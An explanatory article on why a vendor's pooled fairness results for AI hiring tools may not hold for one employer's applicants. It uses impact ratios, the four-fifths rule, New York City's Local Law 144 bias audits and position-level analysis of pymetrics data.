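# Why a vendor's fairness results may not hold for one employer's applicants

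## What a vendor's fairness result says

Many employers use hiring software that reads CVs, marks tests or scores recorded interviews, then recommends whom a recruiter should see next. Such a tool can unintentionally pass over one group of people more often than another, so the vendor (the company that builds or sells the tool) usually tests for differences between groups and gives its customers the results. A single customer often has too few applicants for a convincing test, so vendors tend to merge the records of several employers. Each employer then receives a figure based largely on other organisations' applicants.

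Suppose a vendor reports that its tool recommended 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, in merged data from several employers. This gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84 for Black applicants, which is acceptable under the usual American rule of thumb. One employer has run the tool on its own applicants, and the tool recommended 75 of 150 White applicants and 14 of 40 Black applicants. That ratio is 0.70, which does not meet the rule of thumb. The employer wants to know whether the vendor's 0.84 holds for its own applicants. Both companies are fictitious, but the vendor's numbers come from an illustrative table in the rules for the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which requires independent audits of hiring tools.

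| Data | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, several employers merged | 412 of 797 (51.7%) | 170 of 390 (43.6%) | 0.84 |
| One employer | 75 of 150 (50.0%) | 14 of 40 (35.0%) | 0.70 |

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool recommends or moves forward. At the employer, this rate is 50% for White applicants and 35% for Black applicants. Some of the 89 people the tool moved forward will fail at interview, so the rates could be quite different if the employer calculated them from job offers.

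The impact ratio compares the rates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For the employer that is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. The group with the highest rate always has a ratio of 1, but which group that is can vary. In the vendor's data it is White applicants. In a second illustration in the New York rules, a single employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Hispanic applicants have the highest share in that example, and White applicants have a ratio of 0.58. Two vendors could therefore both report a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants while comparing them with different groups.

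An impact ratio also doesn't show the selection rates used to calculate it. If a tool passes 96% of one group and 80% of another, it rejects the second group five times as often, yet the ratio is 0.83, which looks mild. If it passes 3% and 2%, the ratio is lower, at 0.67, but the difference is only one applicant in a hundred. Readers need both selection rates to interpret the ratio.

Adverse impact is a selection rate for one group that is substantially lower than another's, whatever the cause or intent. The book *Adverse Impact Analysis* distinguishes this statistical result from disparate impact, the legal framework for deciding whether such a result breaks the law, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, a disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the complainant must show that a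 particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An impact ratio is relevant to the first step, but it is not enough to decide any of the three.

### The four-fifths rule and its companion test

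The usual American test for a "substantially lower" selection rate is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above that threshold that way (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The vendor's ratio of 0.84 is above the 0.80 threshold, while the employer's 0.70 is below it.

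The employer missed the four-fifths rule by two applicants. Four-fifths of its White selection rate is 40%, or 16 of its 40 Black applicants, and the tool recommended 14.

This is why analysts pair the rule with a test of statistical significance. The test assumes that the tool's underlying rate is the same for both groups, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, analysts call a gap significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. On the ordinary large-sample test for two proportions, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the vendor's about 0.9% of the time, and one at least as large as the employer's about 9% of the time.

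The two tests give conflicting results for both sets of data. The vendor's result passes the four-fifths rule even though the gap between the two groups is statistically significant, while the employer's fails the rule with a gap that is not significant. This is mostly because of sample size. The vendor has 1,187 applicants in these groups, enough to show that a fairly small gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The employer has 190, too few to show this even for a larger gap.

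Under the Guidelines, a difference smaller than the rule's threshold may still constitute adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, so the 0.84 ratio did not rule out adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines also allow evidence from a longer period, or from use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A vendor's pooled result (a figure computed from the merged applicants of several employers or positions) might be evidence of the second kind, but only if the circumstances are similar.

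The four-fifths rule is still imprecise. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), an analysis of the rule's arithmetic, describes it as intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. The rule is best treated as a reason to look further.

### Where the rule stands at the end of 2026

As of the last report, in October 2026, the Guidelines were still in force but close to withdrawal. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department cut disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) called the Guidelines unconstitutional for attaching liability to unequal effects without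 regard to likely intent, but acknowledged that they were "still in effect today". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October the rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A final rule may have followed, and an employer can check the Federal Register for one before citing the Guidelines as current.

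Withdrawing the federal text would not remove the underlying liability. Congress wrote the disparate-impact framework into Title VII in 1991, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Some states are moving the other way. Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York City's audit rules define the impact ratio separately, so the calculation will remain in use there even if the federal text is withdrawn.

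### Measures that need to know who would do the job well

An auditor computes an impact ratio from only each applicant's group and the tool's decision. Researchers on algorithmic fairness often prefer measures that also depend on whether the tool picked the right people.

Error rates by group are one such measure. The false negative rate is the share of a group's capable applicants, those who would do the job well, whom the tool turns away. The false positive rate is the share of the group's other applicants, those who would do it badly, whom the tool recommends. If the false negative rate is higher for Black applicants, the tool is more likely to turn away capable Black applicants than capable applicants from other groups, whatever its selection rates. Calibration by group concerns the tool's scores. A tool is calibrated if applicants with the same score are equally likely to do well, whichever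 group they belong to.

A tool's error rates can differ widely while its impact ratio stays the same. Suppose that 14 of the employer's 40 Black applicants would do the job well. The tool may have selected exactly those 14, for a false negative rate of zero, or it may have selected 7 of them and 7 others, turning away half of the good candidates. The impact ratio is 0.70 either way. A good ratio is also no evidence of validity, the extent to which a score predicts or reflects what the job requires, because a tool that chose applicants at random would be useless and still tend towards a ratio of 1. A poor ratio doesn't prove that the scores are wrong either, since the groups who applied to this employer may have differed in relevant experience.

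Vendors still report impact ratios, largely because selection rates are available the day selections are made. An employer learns how well people perform only after hiring them, often months later, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

### A tool, a population, a cut-off and a period

All of these measures describe how a particular tool handled a particular group of people. The figure can change when the tool is used on a different group, even if the software stays the same.

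The most obvious source of difference is the applicants. A hospital recruiting nurses and a warehouse recruiting drivers will draw applicants with different histories, and the differences between groups may not be the same at both. A tool that gives weight to unbroken employment will produce a wide gap where one group has more career breaks and hardly any gap where breaks are equally common. Pooling employers averages out these differences, and a small employer barely affects the average. If the employer in the example had been in the vendor's pool, its 190 applicants would have lowered the pooled ratio only from 0.86 to 0.84.

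The cut-off is the score, or the rank, above which applicants move forward, and the employer often sets it. In the vendor's data, the tool passes about half of White applicants. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the vendor's selection rates imply that the average Black applicant scores about a fifth of a standard deviation below the average White applicant. Suppose an employer with the same applicants sets a cut-off that only the top tenth of White applicants pass, and applies it to everyone. It would select about 6.9% of Black applicants, and the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate would fall from 0.84 to 0.69. The ratio falls, even though no applicant's score has changed, because the stricter cut-off is further out in the tails of the two curves, where a small difference in averages makes a large proportional difference in how many applicants pass.

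A fairness result can also go out of date, because vendors retrain their tools and labour markets change. New York City's law therefore limits the age of an audit to one year. If each employer can choose its own settings or criteria, the tool that was tested may also differ from the one a given employer uses.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a tool was evaluated on and the data it is used on. Such differences include different applicants, different jobs and a later year. A stricter cut-off is not strictly a distribution shift, because the data stay the same, but an employer has to check for it just as carefully. Shift is not always harmful, since an employer's applicants may differ from the vendor's in many ways that leave the ratio unchanged, and some differences will improve it.

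The low ratio at the employer with 0.70 has at least two possible explanations. Its applicants or its cut-off may differ from the vendor's in a way that lowers the selection rate of Black applicants, in which case the ratio will probably stay low with the next 190 applicants. Or the tool may be performing much as it did for the vendor, and the ratio in this batch was low by chance. If the vendor's ratio had held exactly, the tool would have recommended about 17 of the 40 Black applicants instead of 14. A difference of three people is too small for the employer to decide between these explanations from its own records. The vendor's single ratio is of limited help because it doesn't show how much the employers in the pool differed from one another.

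## Reading a vendor's bias audit

The employer with the 0.70 ratio can learn more from the audit report behind its vendor's 0.84 than from the number itself. Many such reports are public because New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers post them. The employer can first check whose applicants supplied the data, for which positions, between what dates and at what cut-off. It can then check whether the applicants were real, how many had no recorded group, and which groups the auditor left out.

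### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods to score, classify or recommend applicants, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the City of New York's rule, a tool meets that last condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law does not cover an employer that counts the score as one of several equal considerations. It also does not cover an employer that only searches a CV bank for people to invite, because the law protects people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion.

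An employer covered by New York City's law may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has audited it in the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. A vendor may commission the audit and give it to customers, but the city holds the employer responsible if no audit exists. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these requirements under a rule that took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

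Local Law 144 requires only that the auditor calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and state how many people were left out because their group was unknown. It does not require results for age or disability, and it sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could therefore keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 under this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

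Some audit reports give a verdict on the tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, contained 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool. A report's tables are therefore more useful to readers than its verdict.

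### A report posted by Pfizer

The drug company Pfizer posted DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which covers several assessments sold by the vendor HireVue. The tool sorts applicants into a top, middle and bottom tier, and Pfizer separates the top two tiers from the bottom one. These are the results by race and ethnicity for the "adaptability" assessment, for internships and new graduates' jobs:

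| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 963 | 69% | Comparison group |
| White | 3,683 | 68% | 0.98 |
| Black or African American | 1,122 | 67% | 0.96 |
| Two or more races | 300 | 67% | 0.94 |
| Asian | 4,602 | 63% | 0.92 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0 | – | – |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0 | – | – |

The ratio for women against men is 0.95. The only figure below 0.8 for this assessment is 0.79, for 63 women of two or more races. These results look good, and the samples are far larger than most employers could assemble alone, but it is harder to tell whether the results hold for Pfizer's applicants.

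### Whose applicants

The data came from "multiple employers", but in describing its method the auditor did not state how many there were or what share of the applicants were Pfizer's. Such omissions are common, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data went into the audit it had posted.

Under section 5-302 of New York City's rule, an audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' real use of the tool. The auditor may take this data from one employer or several. An employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has given the auditor historical data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. If the employer with the 0.70 ratio hired in New York, it would have to give the auditor the records of its 190 applicants before it could rely on the vendor's audit.

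An employer's data might hardly show in a pooled audit's results. The rule sets no minimum share for any one employer and does not require the auditor to report each contributor's figures separately. In one of the rule's examples, an employer has three years of data, enough for a statistically significant audit of its own, but may still rely on a pooled audit if it gives the auditor that data. So an employer whose own ratio is poor can lawfully publish the pool's better one.

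How the auditor combined employers' results also matters. In the HireVue report, DCI Consulting Group calculated results separately for each "implementation", meaning one employer's use of the tool, because the jobs, the context and the applicant pools "cannot be assumed to be equivalent". It then added up the applicants, averaged the selection rates, and averaged the impact ratios on a logarithmic scale. This has an advantage over merging everyone into one table because it compares groups only within the same implementation. But an average can still hide a bad result. If three implementations have ratios of 0.70, 0.95 and 1.20, their logarithmic average is the cube root of 0.70 × 0.95 × 1.20, or 0.93. A reader who sees only the 0.93 can't tell that one implementation had a ratio of 0.70.

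The averaging also explains why some published ratios exceed 1, which should be impossible if each group is always compared with the most selected group. The auditor needs one comparison group for all the implementations, and that group may not have the highest average rate. In the adaptability results, for example, Black women have a ratio of 1.01 against Black men. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, most of which were HireVue audits by the same firm.

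The researchers also found the same figures in reports posted by different employers. HireVue audits on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses. All the repeated results they identified were in DCI's audits, and all but one described HireVue tools. Pooling is a plausible and lawful explanation, although the researchers could not establish the cause in every case. If four companies post the same table, an employer comparing vendors has only one piece of evidence about the tool.

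### Which positions and what dates

The City of New York's guidance of June 2023 lets companies that hire for different positions rely on the same pooled audit, on the same two conditions as before. The Pfizer report at least limits its tables to internships and jobs for new graduates, whereas Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the position in 62% of audits. A hospital that buys a tool to screen nurses should find out whether the audit data included any nurses.

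A summary can contain several dates, which are easy to misread. The "distribution date" is the day the employer began using the tool, and the one-year limit on relying on an audit runs from the audit date. Neither shows when the applicants applied. Pfizer's report is dated July 2023, but the applicants it covers took the assessment between January 2021 and December 2022. An employer still relying on that audit in July 2024, when the year ended, would have been using some evidence that was three and a half years old.

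The city does not say how recent the data must be. In its guidance, it asks only that an auditor who limits the data to a period or region explain why. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as before. An employer can't learn anything about the past year from a new audit of old data.

A bias audit should list the tool's version alongside the dates. Without a version number, the researchers could not tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 came from the applicants or from the software.

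### At what cut-off

If a tool recommends or rejects people, the auditor counts those it moved forward. When a tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The scoring rate therefore describes what would happen if every employer took roughly the top half of applicants, though few employers with a popular vacancy can interview that many.

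A stricter cut-off can produce a much lower ratio from the same scores. The vendor's ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.69 when only the top tenth of White applicants passed. An audit can therefore follow the rule and still report the ratio for a cut-off that the employer never uses. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off for this reason and recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the score range.

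Pfizer's report does better on this question because its tables use the boundary between tiers that Pfizer applies. About two-thirds of applicants pass that boundary, so an employer that accepts only the top tier needs a different table. DCI Consulting Group also warns that the tier boundaries "may or may not reflect" how each employer in the pool used the assessment.

A reader should also check what "selected" means. HackerRank, a vendor of coding tests, posted audits of a plagiarism detector, where "selected" means flagged for suspected plagiarism. A group with a ratio of 0.7 in those audits would therefore be the one the tool flagged less often.

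### Real or invented applicants

Under Local Law 144, "test data" is any data that did not come from an employer's use of the tool. An employer may rely on test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", and the audit summary must explain why the auditor used it and where it came from. New York City has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set a standard for test data, so the auditor decides both.

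In the rule's examples, an employer that has never used the tool may start with an audit based on test data. An employment agency with six months of records, too few for an audit of its own, may rely on test data again when its first audit expires or contribute those records to a pooled audit. An employer with three years of significant data is not allowed to use test data.

In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 75% of reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the other 9%. Some of the test data is hard to defend. One audit filled in applicants' scores with a standard random-number function, and another used a test set in which every group had the same selection rate. If an auditor draws scores at random without regard to group, the impact ratio will tend towards 1 whatever the tool would have done with real people, so the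 report contains no evidence about the tool.

An auditor could get better test data by running the actual tool on realistic applications, which might show that it treats similar CVs differently. This still would not give an employer its selection rates, because those depend on who applies.

### How many people of unknown group

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits reported that this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants whose group was unknown far outnumbered the rest. The city does not let auditors infer a person's group from other data. Auditors instead leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there were.

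That number lets a reader work out how far the ratio could move. Gerchick and colleagues did this by supposing that all the missing people belonged to the group in question. At one extreme the tool rejected every one of them, and at the other it selected every one:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Dividing both ends of the range by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the lowest and highest impact ratios. The calculation does not change the other groups' rates.

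In the running example, the vendor notes that the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose race was missing for all 250. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black. If all 250 were also Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate falls to 170 ÷ 640, or 26.6%. Dividing that by the White rate of 51.7% gives a ratio of 0.51. If the tool instead selected all 250, the Black rate is 420 ÷ 640, or 65.6%, and the ratio is 1.27.

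It is very unlikely that all 250 applicants who withheld their race were Black. A milder assumption is that they have the same mix of groups as the applicants whose race is known, 15% of whom are Black. That adds about 38 Black applicants instead of 250 and narrows the range considerably.

| Assumption about the 250 people | Black applicants added | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
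| All are Black | 250 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Same mix as the known applicants | 38 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Gerchick and colleagues applied both assumptions to the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing. When all the missing people could belong to one group, 70% of impact ratios had a lowest possible value below 0.8. When the missing people had the same mix as the known ones, 28% did. The researchers thought the first assumption was unlikely to hold in practice and described their bounds as demonstrative. They still preferred it, partly because it assumes the least about who the missing people are. From their reading of earlier research, the second assumption also seemed unlikely to hold.

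Both percentages are based on the worst case, in which the tool rejected every missing person in the group, so neither estimates how many tools have adverse impact. An auditor can usually check this assumption, because historical data should include whether the tool selected each person, even if their race is unknown. If the tool selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 of the missing people could be both Black and rejected, and the lowest ratio under the harsher assumption rises from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish selection rates for people of unknown group. An employer can ask for these rates even though the law doesn't require them.

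A small amount of missing data matters much less. In the adaptability table that Pfizer posted, 190 people had no recorded race and 10,670 had one. If we treat the averaged rates as ordinary ones, the harsher assumption lowers the ratio for Black applicants from 0.96 to roughly 0.83, still above the four-fifths threshold. For the 300 applicants of two or more races, the same 190 people could lower the ratio from 0.94 to about 0.59.

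### Which groups the auditor left out

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can usually calculate the missing ratio.

In the city's own illustration, the source of the vendor's numbers, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The table includes just 17 of them, 0.7% of its applicants, so an auditor could have left the ratio out and published an audit with no ratio below 0.8. But the tool selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so the 0.79 is too unstable to be good evidence of adverse impact.

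The exclusion is flawed because it depends on a group's share of the data and ignores its size. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, a group of 900 falls below 2%, even though it is large enough to give a useful selection rate. The share is also calculated for the whole pool, not for each employer. A group that is 1% of a national pool may be a fifth of the applicants at one employer in Alaska or Hawaii, and that employer would get no ratio for the group.

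The table in Pfizer's report gives a count of zero for Native American and Native Hawaiian applicants. For each implementation, DCI Consulting Group analysed a group only if it made up at least 2% of the sample and had at least three people above the threshold and three below. A reader therefore can't tell from the table alone whether nobody from these groups applied or too few did at any one employer to meet the minimum.

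### What the published audits show as a group

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together. When the researchers counted each breakdown separately, such as the results by race for one tool, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-White group had a selection or scoring rate below four-fifths of the White rate. The others had no clear pattern.

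An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), found that nearly all audits reported ratios above 0.8. By Gerchick and colleagues' account, 96% of the 386 ratios in its 13 distinct reports were above that threshold. This is compatible with the 53%, because those reports have about 30 ratios each, and if 4% of ratios are low, the average report has slightly more than one low ratio. With 30 ratios, some for very small groups, a low one will sometimes appear by chance. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half of these tools have adverse impact, and a report with one low ratio may be no worse than a report with none.

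Tools with published audits are also unlikely to be typical of the tools in use. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They may have had no such tool, decided that their tool fell outside the definition, or posted the report where nobody could find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that complied but not the ones that didn't.

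Employers also have a reason to hold back bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could attract a discrimination claim that costs far more than the fines for posting nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may help explain why the published ratios look so good. If so, an employer that compares its vendor's 0.84 with other posted audits is using a sample skewed toward good results.

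Even a careful auditor may not get enough data to answer the questions above. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the New York audits and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the model and the records. In most of the interviews, people also complained that the four-fifths rule was a flawed target that auditors had to address to satisfy clients. The study is small, and not every auditor with published work agreed to take part, but its findings are consistent with the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found in the reports.

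### Enforcement

The city may not have checked a posted audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same set. Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, yet 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

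Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the possible breaches concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They have an interest in the subject because they were writing for DCI, which sells audits under this law and produced the HireVue report, but their figures of 32 and 17 match DLA Piper's. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 possible breaches fully, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread.

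The department has since become more active generally. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Closer enforcement of Local Law 144 should produce more complete reports, but it would not improve the ratios in them, because the law penalises a missing audit or notice but not a low ratio.

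### The case for pooled audits

The most important advantage of pooling is sample size, and an employer that dismissed every pooled audit would often have no audit results to use. The employer in the example has 40 Black applicants and selects 35% of them, so the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 15 percentage points. For the vendor's 390 Black applicants, the margin is about 5 points. For even smaller groups, a single employer may wait years before it has enough applicants to calculate anything useful.

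A shared audit can also save money because it serves all of a vendor's customers, including small companies that could not pay for their own. An employer that is still choosing a tool has no results of its own, so other employers' experience is the best real-world evidence it can get. The city's rule makes an exception for first-time users for this reason, or at least with this effect.

A pooled audit is also good at detecting when a tool marks down a particular group at nearly every employer, and it will show the problem clearly long before any one employer's data could. A poor pooled ratio should therefore worry every customer, but a good one is weaker evidence that the tool is fair to any one employer's applicants.

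Most of these advantages remain if the auditor also reports results for each employer. This would have taken little extra work in the HireVue audit, since the auditor calculated each implementation's ratios before averaging them.

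## Asking for results by employer and position

The vendor's merged ratio of 0.84 could come from a tool whose ratio is near 0.84 at every employer, or from one whose ratio is 0.70 at half of them and nearly 1.00 at the rest. An employer can't tell which from the merged figure, so it should ask the vendor for position-level results, which are the same figures calculated for one position at one employer.

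### How merging misleads

Suppose the vendor has a second customer the same size as the employer with the 0.70 ratio, and the tool recommends half of each group there.

| Data | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 75 of 150 (50%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Second employer | 75 of 150 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Merged | 150 of 300 (50%) | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 0.85 |

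The merged ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but it is higher than the first employer's own ratio and lower than the second's. Merging results across jobs can have the same effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out.

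Merging employers' results can also create a gap in selection rates that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 60% of its applicants and another selects 20%, and within each employer the rate is the same for White and Black applicants. Each group has 1,000 applicants, but 80% of the White applicants apply to the first employer and 80% of the Black applicants apply to the second. In the merged results, 52% of White applicants and 28% of Black applicants are selected.

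| Data | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer selecting 60% | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Employer selecting 20% | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 1.00 |
| Merged | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0.54 |

The 0.54 comes entirely from where people applied. A vendor that retrained its tool in response would be trying to fix a gap that neither employer has.

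Merging can even reverse a gap, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that 80% of Black applicants now apply to the less selective of the same two employers and 80% of White applicants to the other. At both, the tool selects Black applicants at 0.70 times the White rate (42% against 60% at the less selective employer, and 14% against 20% at the other). The merged rates are 36.4% for Black applicants and 28% for White applicants. White applicants now appear disadvantaged, with a ratio of 0.77, although the tool selected Black applicants less often at both employers.

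False gaps and reversals occur only if the employers differ in how selective they are and the groups apply to them in different proportions. Otherwise the merged ratio lies between the employers' own ratios, as in the first example. An auditor can avoid both problems by calculating each employer's ratio before averaging, as DCI Consulting Group did for HireVue.

### One vendor's results, position by position

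*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) compares merged results with results for each position, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The researchers analysed each position separately because the US Guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet could still select men and women at the same overall rate. An employer with several kinds of job can therefore miss discrimination within a job if it merges its own records. The researchers also note that New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 does not address the difference between merged and position-level ratios.

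Applicants play 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. At the average position, it recommends 58% of applicants. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees' gameplay is used to train it, so two employers hiring for similar jobs can get different models. The data include 555 models, only 42 of which served more than one employer. A merged result for pymetrics therefore averages over hundreds of models as well as over employers.

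At each position, the researchers compared each racial group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant (a z statistic of at least 1.96, the usual 5% threshold). They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so their main results use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

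| Group | Merged selection rate | Merged ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

No merged ratio is below 0.8, even for the smaller racial groups that the table omits. Yet even after the correction, the tool had adverse impact on Black applicants at 82 positions and on Asian applicants at 47. The uncorrected figures are also useful because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, an enforcement agency may investigate only the employers whose positions show adverse impact, and would not necessarily correct for all the other positions in a vendor's records.

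The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants. It excludes the other 974 positions, which are more than half of the total. Fortune (2026) incorrectly describes the figure as a share of the jobs in the dataset.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of all applications from that group. The 47 positions received 115,317 applications from Asian applicants, 14.7% of that group's total. Both percentages are well above the affected positions' share of all positions because those positions tended to be large. That pattern partly reflects the statistical test, since a gap of a given size is easier to confirm with more applicants. Some smaller positions may have had equally low ratios that were not statistically significant.

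The researchers also calculated how many more applications the tool would have recommended at the affected positions if it had matched the rate of the most selected group. This shortfall was 11,513 applications for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants. For Black applicants, it was about 29 for every 100 applications to those positions. Even if the tool had recommended everyone in the most selected groups, that shortfall would mean an overall ratio of about 0.71, so the affected positions taken together were well below the threshold.

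A breakdown by type of job would not have been enough to find them. These are the results for Black applicants in six occupational groups:

| Occupational group | Positions tested | Average ratio | Positions with adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 2 (3%) |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 5 (15%) |
| Business and financial operations | 115 | 0.83 | 16 (14%) |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 3 (7%) |
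| Computer and mathematical | 48 | 0.81 | 8 (17%) |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 2 (25%) |

Architecture and engineering is the only job family with an average below 0.8. Management has a better average than office support but twice the share of affected positions, though the numbers are small. An employer that asks its vendor only for results by job family may therefore get a more specific average that still looks reassuring even when some positions are affected.

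Position-level results can also confirm a good pooled result. The pooled selection rates were 55.1% for women and 55.7% for men, and the researchers found adverse impact on women at only 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested. This vendor's pooled rates were a reasonable guide to differences by sex but a poor guide to differences by race.

### What the vendor's own evidence could show

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it proactively removes bias from each of its algorithms to comply with EEOC regulations. Two earlier studies supported that claim, and neither contradicts the position-level results.

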